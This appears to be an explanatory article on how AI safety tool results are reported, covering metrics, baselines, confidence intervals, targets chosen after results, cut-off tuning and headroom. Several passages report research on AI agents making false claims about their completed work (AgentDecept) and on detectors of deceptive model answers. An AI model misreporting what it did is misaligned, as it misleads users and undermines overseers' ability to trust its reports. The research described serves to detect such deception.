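# Targets set after the results and baselines left out: how AI safety results are reported

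## What does a claim about an AI safety tool consist of?

An AI safety tool is anything that developers add to an AI model, or do to it, to reduce harm. Some tools run alongside the model, such as an input filter that checks each request before the model answers, or a monitor that tracks what the model writes or does. Others are training methods that change the model itself, for example so that it refuses to help build a weapon. Companies and research groups test these tools on collections of prompts (the requests a user might type) and publish the scores in papers, on product pages and in model reports, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. A customer or regulator who has not run the test has to rely on the published scores.

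A typical claim is that a tool "blocks 92% of harmful requests, above our 90% target". To judge it, a reader needs to know the metric, the test set, the target, the baseline, the ceiling and the uncertainty. This claim gives only the metric and the target.

In an invented example, a company tests its chatbot with 500 harmful prompts. The model alone refuses 400 of them. The company already owns a keyword filter, which looks for words on a fixed list, and with that filter on, the system stops 450. With a new tool in place of the filter, it stops 460. The new tool also blocks 30 of 500 harmless prompts.

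| System | Prompts | Stopped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 500 harmful | 400 | 80% | ±3.5 points |
| With keyword filter | 500 harmful | 450 | 90% | ±2.6 points |
| With new tool | 500 harmful | 460 | 92% | ±2.4 points |
| With new tool | 500 harmless | 30 | 6% | ±2.1 points |

### The parts of the claim

The metric is the quantity that the tester counts, here the share of harmful prompts that get no harmful answer. Saying that the tool "blocks" 92% of the prompts slightly overstates its effect, since the model would have refused 400 of the 500 without it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 public safety tests and found that 79% used pass/fail counts of this kind as their main or only metric. They object that a refusal rate is a stand-in for harm, with no known way to convert one into the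 other. They also recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability". The 92% describes what happened to these 500 prompts and does not give the chance that the next attacker will fail.

Testers also have to decide which answers count as harmful, and they often use a second AI model, called the judge, to do this. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts that users disguise by encoding them, the judge was meant to detect successful attacks, but it wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of plainly worded harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the rate at which it flagged answers was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate, so it was detecting any answer that was not a refusal. The researchers published no attack-success figure.

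The number of harmful prompts a tool blocks should be reported with the number of harmless prompts it blocks, because a tool that blocks everything stops 100% of the harmful ones. In the example, the figure for harmless prompts is 6%, which the company's sentence omits.

The test set is the collection of prompts behind the score. A reader needs to know its size, where it came from, and whether the people who built the tool had seen it. A held-out test uses prompts kept from them. Size matters because a score of 92% could mean 46 prompts out of 50 or 4,600 out of 5,000, yet it is often missing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

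The unit being counted also matters. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive responses, so the share of responses that are harmful concerns them most, and readers cannot calculate it from the card.

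Another consideration is whether the test prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This finding is weaker than it may sound because the queries came from ordinary users, and attacks ought to look different from those. Nobody outside the companies seems to have a large collection of real attacks to compare with.

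The target is the score a result must reach to count as a success. In the example it is 90%, which the keyword filter already achieves, so a new tool could meet it without improving on the filter. The company doesn't say in its sentence where the number came from.

The baseline is the score of what the tool is compared with, such as the unprotected model at 80%, the keyword filter at 90%, or in other settings a simpler method or a human expert. The same result can be alarming or unremarkable depending on the baseline. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives the example of a model that refuses 99% of harmless prompts once they are encoded. If the model refuses 10% of the same prompts in plain text, the encoding has badly impaired it, but if it refuses 95%, the encoding has changed very little.

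The ceiling is the best score the tester assumes is possible, often 100% by convention. If some of the 500 "harmful" prompts are mislabeled and actually harmless, a perfect tool would let them through and score below 100%.

Uncertainty comes from the fact that 500 prompts are a sample of all the harmful prompts that people could write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard treatment. For a pass/fail score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the new tool:

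√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.0121, and 1.96 × 0.0121 ≈ 0.024

The interval therefore runs from about 89.6% to 94.4%. If the company drew many sets of 500 prompts from the same source and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the tool's true rate on that source. The tool scored above 90% on the prompts tested, but the 90% target lies inside the interval, so the data are also compatible with a true rate slightly below the target.

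The lower end of the interval is only just below 90%, and its exact position matters little. Two more stopped prompts, 462 in all, would have moved it just above 90%. A score of 92% on 50 prompts would have an interval of about ±7.5 points, too wide to help much in judging whether the true rate is above 90%.

According to Yu and colleagues, safety benchmarks typically give single figures with no interval. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, however, gives a 95% interval for every score, including scores for refusing harmless requests. Most of its harmful test sets contain between 500 and 800 dialogues, so the invented example is realistic in size. In the paper's clearest comparison, the method's average beat the strongest rival's by nearly nine times the half-width of the interval (the number after the ±). In the invented example, the new tool's lead over the keyword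 filter is less than one half-width.

Test writers often produce prompts in families by rewording a template, and a tool that catches one member of a family tends to catch the others. Five hundred related prompts therefore carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to safety tests, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The company's 500 prompts would then carry as much information as about 263 unrelated ones, and the interval would widen to roughly ±3.3 points. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

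The other complication can help the developer. When two tools face the same prompts, Miller advises comparing them prompt by prompt instead of by their totals. Suppose the new tool stops every prompt the keyword filter stopped, plus ten more. The interval for the 2-point difference is then about 0.8 to 3.2, and the new tool is better on this kind of prompt. Now suppose it stops 40 prompts the filter missed but lets through 30 the filter caught. The totals are still 460 and 450, but the interval is about −1.3 to 5.3, and the filter may be just as good. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell which case applies.

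### Target, cut-off and risk threshold

Writers on AI safety use the word "threshold" for a target and for two other, largely unrelated things.

Many filters score each prompt for how harmful it looks and block it if the score passes a set value, called the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more harm but also blocks more innocent requests, so the 92% and the 6% in the example, which come from the same cut-off, should be read together. To compare filters fairly, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each one to the lowest cut-off that flags no more than 5% of safe items. The invented tool blocks 6% of innocent requests, so it would need a higher cut-off, which would probably reduce its 92%.

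How far it would drop depends on the filter. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a filter that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% are at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold for flagging an item. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the filter's recall (the share of harmful items it catches) fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

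A risk threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer says it will add safeguards to an AI model or hold it back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

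Terminology varies. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, uses "risk threshold" only for a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of harm, like those aviation regulators set per flight hour. It calls a limit on what a model can do a "capability threshold", and reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds because nobody can yet estimate the likelihoods well. Both kinds of limit serve the same purpose, and "risk threshold" is a convenient name for either.

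A developer wants a safety tool to reach its target but does not want a model to reach a risk threshold. The two are connected through safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers usually ask whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the model is acceptable with safeguards in place. A figure such as "blocks 92%" is evidence on the second question, so a weak claim about a tool can end up supporting the release of a dangerous model.

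"Headroom" also has two meanings. It can mean the room left to improve, from the baseline up to the ceiling, and a developer who reports having "closed most of the gap" is claiming to have covered most of that distance. It can also mean the margin between a result and a limit. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses this second idea, though not the word. In it, sixteen organisations undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to monitor how close their models come to breaching them. A large margin of this kind is reassuring, whereas a lot of room left to improve means that the tool still misses a lot.

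### Targets fixed before and after the results

A reader of the company's sentence also cannot tell when the company settled on 90%. A target is pre-specified if the developer fixed and recorded it before seeing the results, and post hoc if the developer chose it afterwards.

Statisticians explain the difference with the story of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around each bullet hole and shows off his aim. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers found a version in John Venn's *The Logic of Chance* of 1866. In *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II*, he credited the story instead to an eighteenth-century Jewish preacher, the Dubner Maggid, whose marksman is a boy with a bow. The earliest version with a Texan that Decision Science News could find is in a 1977 article by Grufferman, who compared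 the marksman's method with the way some clusters of leukemia had been reported. Investigators would notice a few cases in one place and then choose the area and time span that fit them best. The cases were real, but boundaries chosen this way could not show whether anything other than chance had brought them together.

Research psychologists call this habit HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Norbert Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) coined the term and defined it as presenting a post hoc hypothesis in a research report as if it had come first. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin compares the results to the bullet holes and the hypotheses to the painted targets. For a safety tool, the bullet hole is the 92% score. If the company set its 90% target only after seeing that score, the tool could not have missed the target, and "above our target" adds no information to the score.

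HARKing, as Kerr defines it, involves pretending that a hypothesis came before the results. A company that writes "we measured 92%, and we now think 90% is a sensible minimum for later versions" has misled nobody. It has explored its data and proposed a standard, which it can then test on fresh prompts. Good targets often start this way. Kerr conceded that it was an open question whether HARKing does more harm than good, though he suspected that it did. Outsiders still need a way to check whether the target or the result came first. Preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan with a third party before the study, is meant to provide one.

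An honest author can still make a misleading claim. Venn thought that people often practise the marksman's deception "unconsciously". An engineer who sees a result of 92% may sincerely remember having had a target of about 90% in mind all along. Faulty tests also mislead honest people, and they tend to make models look too safe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* lists ten defects in safety testing, of which six had this effect and only one exaggerated the success of attacks. A tester who finds that every attack failed has little reason to look for a bug.

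## What goes wrong when a target is set after the results?

Passing a target is evidence for a tool only if a worse tool would probably have failed. Suppose the company in the example had fixed its 90% target before testing on 500 prompts. A tool that really stops 92% of such prompts would reach the target about 95% of the time, and one that stops 87% would reach it about 2.4% of the time. The better tool is therefore about 40 times as likely to pass, so a pass is good reason to think the company has the better tool.

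If the company instead waits for the score and sets the target two points below it, the target is about 90% for the better tool and about 85% for the worse one. Both tools always pass, so readers can no longer use a pass to tell them apart.

Most cases are less clear-cut. A developer may set the 90% target in advance but leave open which metric, test set, scoring rule or version of the tool it will apply to. The tool can still fail, but a poor tool has several chances to pass, and each extra chance makes a pass weaker evidence that the tool works.

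### Choosing among metrics and test sets

A tool that falls short of the required standard on ten metrics may still pass one of them by luck. If each metric has a 5% chance of such a false pass and the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty metrics it is about 64%. A developer who tests ten metrics and publishes only the one that passed has reported a real measurement, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine will think the risk of a false pass was 5%.

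Metrics computed from the same answers are rarely independent. For example, a refusal rate and a judge's harm rating on the same 500 prompts tend to rise and fall together. If two metrics always agree, the second adds no further chance of passing by luck. The 40% figure is therefore more realistic for ten separate test sets than for ten ways of scoring one.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false pass by the number of metrics. If each of ten metrics has only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, the overall risk stays just under 5%. This works only if the developer discloses how many metrics there were. The developer can also announce beforehand that the tool must pass all ten, so that extra metrics make a false pass less likely.

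The choice of test set can matter far more than luck, because tests with similar labels measure different things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. With no extra software around them, the models gave the safe answer 91% of the time on a test of social bias and 84% on a test of common misconceptions. They scored 75% on a test of whether they refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and 34% on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether they resist agreeing with the user's stated opinions. A developer with these scores who had promised "at least 80% on a safety benchmark" could pass by choosing either of the first two tests after seeing the results, but would fail on either of the others.

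### The best of many versions

Developers usually build a tool in many versions, changing the training data or the wording of its instructions, and keep the version that scores best. On average, that version's score is higher than its true performance, even if every test was fair.

Suppose a company builds 20 versions, all of which truly stop 90% of harmful prompts, and tests each on 500 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore show about 90 + 1.87 × 1.34 ≈ 92.5%. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts:

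| Versions, all truly at 90% | Average best score, 500 prompts | Average best score, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | about 91.5% | about 90.5% |
| 20 | about 92.5% | about 90.8% |
| 150 | about 93.5% | about 91.1% |

The last row is not far-fetched, since a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 reported the best of about 150 methods.

This makes the invented company's claim look weaker. Its new tool stopped 92% of the prompts and its old keyword filter stopped 90%. If the company had built 20 versions of the new tool, none of them any better than the filter, the chance that at least one scored 92% or more would be about 79%. The 95% interval does little to guard against this error. Around a best score of 92.5%, it runs from about 90.2% to 94.8%, which excludes the true rate of 90%, because the formula assumes one tool and one test.

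These figures apply when each version is tested on its own set of prompts. Companies more often give every version the same 500. An easy batch then raises all the scores together, so the winner's advantage is smaller. If the correlation between the versions' scores is 0.5, the average best score falls from 92.5% to about 91.8%.

It is still reasonable to pick the top scorer. If the versions differ, the top scorer is probably one of the better ones, and only its score needs correcting. The size of the correction depends on how much the versions differ. If their true rates vary about as much as scores would by chance alone, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The simplest correction is to retest only the winner on new prompts. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new score is unbiased.

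### Choosing a detector's cut-off

A detector that gives each item a score is in effect a different detector at each possible cut-off. Medical researchers, who have studied this problem for decades, describe a test by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, which AI researchers usually call recall, is the share of ill people whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

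*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* illustrates the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity with a blood measure that doctors use to decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. At a cut-off of 0.08, the measure flagged 98% of the men with disease (its sensitivity) but also 84% of those without it (a specificity of 16%). Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6% and cut specificity to 3%. The change would catch 16 more of every 1,000 men with disease, but send another 130 of every 1,000 without it for a biopsy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, which can't be determined from the data.

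An AI detector can be much more sensitive to the choice. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and checked whether their reports to the user matched what they had done. It then fed transcripts of the work into a second model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise deception from that model's internal activity. The probe for outright false claims had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979, meaning it had a 97.9% chance of scoring a random deceptive case above a random honest one.

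In 37 runs, an agent made a false claim. With the cut-off set to allow false alarms on 1% of innocent turns (a turn is one step of the agent's work), the probe caught seven of them. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. Zhang and colleagues published all three results. A developer could truthfully advertise the same probe as catching 19%, 57% or 100% of false claims, and one who chose the limit after seeing the results would be tempted to choose 5% and advertise 100%.

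The 5% limit is also less strict than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but detections per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, 56% of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one at the 5% limit, compared with 15% at the 1% limit. False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower both figures, but anyone investigating every flagged run would still have to check many honest runs to get the perfect detection rate.

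A developer who reports both sides of this trade-off misleads nobody. The bias appears when the developer uses the same data to choose the cut-off and to measure how well it works. In any sample, a few harmless items happen to score unusually low and a few harmful ones unusually high. The cut-off that looks best gains most from these accidents, which will not recur in new data. In simulations, a medical test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 84% appears to reach about 90% on each when the researchers choose the cut-off and measure accuracy on the same 40 people. With 200 people, the apparent figure falls to about 86%, because each accident has less effect in a larger sample.

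Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the bias with real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire, covering 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated this pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in the pool was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In each sample they picked the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as most researchers in the field do, and compared its apparent accuracy with the figures for the whole pool. They also recorded what each sample would have shown if its researchers had simply used 8. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

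| People per sample | Sensitivity, best-looking cut-off | Specificity, best-looking cut-off | Sensitivity, preset cut-off of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Sensitivity came out too high and specificity hardly moved, whereas both rose in the simulations. Levis and colleagues attribute this partly to how few people had depression. In a sample of 100, only about ten did, so sensitivity was based on about ten people and specificity on the other ninety. Tests of AI detectors often have the same imbalance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. If the depression results carry over, the share of harmful cases caught is the figure most likely to be overstated in such a test, and it is also the figure a developer is most likely to advertise.

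The chosen cut-offs also varied widely, from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people drawn from the same pool. Small samples are normal in this field. A review that Levis and colleagues cite covered 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 people and about 20 cases of depression per study. About three-quarters of the studies found a cut-off other than the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended it for patients like theirs. Many of these recommendations may have been based on chance variation.

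### When a useless measure appears to work

Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can also make a worthless measure look useful. In the 1990s, cancer researchers looking for tumour markers (substances or cell properties that predict how long a patient will survive) often tried every observed value of a marker as a cut-off. Each time, they split the patients into a high and a low group and compared the groups' survival. They kept the split with the smallest P-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the marker had no connection with survival. By convention, a P-value below 0.05 counts as a finding, so a worthless marker should produce a finding 5% of the time.

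Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned cancer researchers that choosing the cutpoint with the smallest P-value produced a false positive about 40% of the time, a figure from a 1994 paper Altman had written with three colleagues. A smallest P-value of 0.002 was roughly equivalent to a P-value of 0.05 from a cutpoint chosen in advance. In a quick look through a few recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer*, Altman found three papers that had used the method or probably had. One of them reported P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two breast cancer markers. After correction, these became 0.29 and 0.06, and neither was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

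Two of the colleagues from the 1994 paper later helped show the effect in data from real patients. *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, by Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, used records of 109 women with breast cancer to find the best cut-off for the S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The best cut-off was 10.7%, with a P-value of 0.007, and patients above it appeared to have 2.4 times the risk of relapse or death. The researchers then shuffled the S-phase values among the patients at random, which destroyed any real connection with survival, and searched for the best cut-off again. They did this 100 times and got a "significant" result 44 times.

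A rate of 44% is what about eleven independent tests would give. The search tried many more cut-offs than that, but neighbouring ones divide the patients almost identically and so add little new chance of a lucky result. This overlap makes it possible to correct the P-value without treating every cut-off as a separate test. The formula that Holländer and colleagues used is

p(corrected) = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1−ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

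Here z is the point on the normal curve that matches the smallest P-value, φ(z) is the height of the curve there, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range whose values the researchers exclude as possible cut-offs. For the breast cancer data, z is about 2.70, ε is 0.1, and the corrected P-value is 0.123. Among the 100 shuffled datasets, the correction reduced the number of significant results from 44 to five, the number expected by chance.

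Estimates of the effect's size were also unreliable. In simulations of a marker with no effect, a standard 95% interval contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The standard interval was fine for markers with strong effects. Tuning the cut-off therefore distorts results most when the effect is weak or absent, so a developer whose filter is close to useless can gain a publishable result from it.

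### Separate tuning data

Splitting the data removes the bias. The developer chooses a cut-off on one part, the tuning data, then freezes it and measures accuracy on the other part. The second part had no influence on the choice, so the cut-off can't be fitted to chance patterns in it, however many cut-offs the developer tried beforehand.

Splitting the data removes the bias but leaves some noise. If a developer tunes a filter to flag 1% of 500 harmless prompts, the cut-off depends on the five or six that score highest, and the filter's true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%. This uncertainty is serious for a detector like the probe in *AgentDecept*, which caught three times as many false claims at a 2% false-alarm rate as at 1%. The developer should report the false-alarm rate found on the test data as well as the intended one. Zhang and colleagues set their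 cut-offs on innocent turns, but they don't say in their main text whether they kept those turns apart from the test data. If they didn't, they chose the cut-offs to give rates of 1%, 2% and 5% on the test data itself, and those rates would differ somewhat on new runs.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models on the judgments of a cheap labeler that often prefers deceptive answers, and used a lie detector to send suspicious answers to a more careful and expensive one. When comparing the trained models, they set the detector's threshold to 99.9% in every experiment, whatever threshold they had used in training, so nobody could improve a result by adjusting it. They measured the false-alarm rate on held-out truthful answers rather than fixing it in advance. However, the same threshold can produce different false-alarm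 rates in different experiments, so readers have to check the false-alarm rate alongside each detection rate. Tuning to a fixed false-alarm rate on separate data makes detection rates easier to compare.

When a dataset is too small to split, Levis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the accuracy at every possible cut-off, not only at the best one. Readers can then look up the result for a cut-off that someone else fixed earlier. A company could also see how a filter performs at the false-alarm rate its users will tolerate.

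### Changing the format or the scoring rule

A developer can also change a score without altering the tool or its cut-off. Gringras tested this in a separate experiment with five models and 220 questions. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version. Every model answered each version twice, once directly and once through a program that collected three answers and merged them, for 4,400 responses in all.

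| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the three safety tests, scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open format than in multiple choice. The format may not explain the whole gap, because Gringras scored the two versions differently. A program read the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while an AI judge assessed the open answers, and a lenient judge could account for part of the gap. The tests were also small, with only 30 questions on misconceptions. The cause hardly matters to a developer who wants a higher score, since choosing a format also means choosing its scoring method.

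The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 42%. In the open version, Opus led with 75% and GPT-5.2 had 60%. Either company could have chosen the format after seeing the results and claimed, with supporting data, to have the safest model of the five.

In the main study, Gringras compared two ways of deciding whether a model had refused: a keyword rule that searched the answer for typical refusal phrases, and an AI judge. Their agreement over 11,622 responses was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two different AI judges on a sample was 0.86. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, information appeared to leak between the steps of a task 39% of the time under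 the keyword rule, compared with 4% under the AI judge. The keyword rule also produced a drop of 28.6 points in one measure of agreement, which disappeared under the AI judge. Gringras had used the keyword rule in an earlier version of the paper, contrary to the preregistered plan, and nearly left these errors in print.

Even the rule for handling unreadable answers can reverse a result. Gringras tested the models inside scaffolds, programs that call a model several times to complete one task. With a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro more often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. On the multiple-choice tests, Gemini scored 1.6 points lower on safety with the scaffold than without it when those answers were counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points higher when they were left out. Both rules are defensible,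 because a user who gets an unreadable answer has not received a safe one, but such an answer is also weak evidence about a model's values.

When there are so many defensible choices, researchers can run the analysis under all of them. Gringras repeated the main analysis in 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered measured safety in all 18, and by 7.3 points in the main analysis. ReAct, another scaffold, had a statistically significant effect in only 12. The map-reduce result therefore doesn't depend on those three choices, but a researcher with a preference could have reported that ReAct had a significant effect or that it didn't.

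However, agreement across 18 analyses can't reveal a flaw that they all share. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the model calls that worked on the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, and four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the safety they had lost, while the fifth recovered none. Much of what looked like unsafe behaviour may therefore have come from models answering an incomplete question.

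### When nobody knew what score was possible

The best defence of setting a target after the results is that nobody could have set a sensible one earlier. The developer of a new kind of tool may have no idea whether to expect 60% or 99%, and could guess so high that a useful tool would fail or so low that any tool would pass.

A developer can be excused for not having a target for the first test, but the first result still doesn't count as a pass. The developer should report the score as a plain measurement, along with the number of versions and metrics tried.

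The defence also applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because a target can be based on what is needed rather than what is achievable. If a company expects 10,000 harmful requests a month and can review 500 harmful answers by hand, it needs a system that stops 95% of the requests, whether or not any existing tool can do so. A target can also be based on the alternative. The company in the earlier example could have said before the test that the new tool must stop more prompts than the keyword filter by some stated amount, without forecasting either score.

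A target that somebody else set without seeing the result, such as a figure in a customer's contract, is also sound, even if the company only finds it later. A post hoc target is weaker when the result influenced it, and here it did not. The problem returns if there are several such figures and the company quotes the one its tool meets.

If none of these is available, the developer can split the test. The company could use 250 of its 500 prompts to find out what the tool can do, set a target of 90%, and test the tool on the other 250. The 95% interval around a score of 92% would widen from ±2.4 to ±3.4 points. A tool that truly stops 92% would pass the second half about 90% of the time, and one that stops 87% would pass about 9% of the time. The better tool would then be about ten times as likely to pass as the worse one, compared with 40 times when the company fixes its target in advance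 and uses all 500 prompts.

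## How is headroom computed?

A developer with no credible target can still report how much of the possible improvement a tool has delivered. The usual measure is headroom closed, the share of the distance from baseline to ceiling that the tool covers:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The result is 1 if the tool reaches the ceiling, 0 if it matches the baseline, and negative if it does worse.

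In the invented example, the new tool stops 92% of harmful prompts and the ceiling is 100%. The unprotected model stops 80%, so the tool closes (92 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 60%, of the headroom. The keyword filter stops 90%, so measured from that baseline the tool closes (92 − 90)/(100 − 90), or 20%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a customer who already has the filter.

For measures where lower is better, such as the share of harmful prompts that get through, the signs change:

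headroom closed = (baseline − score) / (baseline − lowest possible score)

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on training AI models with imperfect labels, uses this form with error rates. In the example, the model alone lets 20% of harmful prompts through and the tool lets 8% through, so the tool again closes (20 − 8)/(20 − 0), or 60%, of the headroom. When the ceiling is a perfect score, the share of headroom closed equals the proportional cut in failures.

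The margin to a target is a different quantity, because it depends on the target and ignores the baseline:

| The 92% score compared with | Difference | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model, 80% | +12 points | 60% |
| Keyword filter, 90% | +2 points | 20% |
| Target of 90% | +2 points | not applicable |
| Target of 95% | −3 points | not applicable |

A tool can therefore close most of the headroom and still miss its target, or meet its target and close none.

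Headroom closed also doesn't show how much harm a tool prevents. A tool that raises the share of harmful requests stopped from 20% to 60% closes half the headroom, and so does one that raises it from 99.8% to 99.9%. For a company that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, the first tool prevents 4,000 harmful answers and the second prevents ten.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they describe a treatment's effect. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving the relative and absolute effects together. Relative effects tend to vary less across groups with different levels of risk, so they are easier to generalise, but on their own they can exaggerate a benefit when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only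 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

### Small errors near the ceiling

The formula divides by the distance from baseline to ceiling, so a small error in the baseline matters more as that distance shrinks. Suppose a tool scores 0.91 on a scale with a ceiling of 1. It closes 25% of the headroom from a baseline of 0.88, 40% from a baseline of 0.85, and 0% from a baseline of 0.91.

Those three baselines could all come from the same system. On 500 prompts, a score of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about ±0.028, or roughly 0.85 to 0.91. A developer who measured the baseline several times on fresh prompts and kept the lowest result could raise the reported figure from 25% to 40% without changing the tool.

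The problem is much milder further from the ceiling. A tool that scores 0.55 from a baseline of 0.40 also closes 25% of the headroom, but moving that baseline by 0.03 in either direction only changes the result to 21% or 29%. In general, a small error in the baseline changes headroom closed by about the error times

(ceiling − score) / (ceiling − baseline)²

This multiplier is 6.25 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

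### Ceilings that nobody can reach

Mislabeled prompts lower the ceiling. If 10 of the 500 "harmful" prompts are harmless, the ceiling is 98%, and the new tool closes 25% of the headroom from the keyword filter instead of 20%. With 25 bad labels, the ceiling is 95% and the tool closes 40%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a guide to testing software that reads medical and other images, warns that the theoretical limit of a metric may be unattainable in practice, which makes scores hard to interpret.

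Lowering the ceiling is legitimate if someone has checked the labels, but it is also an easy way to improve a disappointing figure. Correcting the labels and rescoring every system is better, because some of the 460 prompts the tool stopped may be mislabeled. If that is impractical, the developer can publish the result for both ceilings.

Different ceilings can also make similar results look far apart. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tests how well a chain of AI agents recovers from an error early in the chain, and reports accuracy as a share of a ceiling. For one model, accuracy was 20.8% in one experiment and 19.2% in another, which came to 36.8% and 22.1% of the ceiling. The accuracies differ by 1.6 points and the shares by almost 15, mainly because the ceiling was about 57% in the first experiment and about 87% in the second.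 The paper prints the accuracies beside the shares for this reason. These shares don't subtract a baseline, but a change of ceiling distorts headroom closed in the same way.

### Averaging over several tests

Developers often run a tool on several test sets and combine the results. If a tool closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the headroom on three test sets, the arithmetic mean is 0.63. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 0.43.

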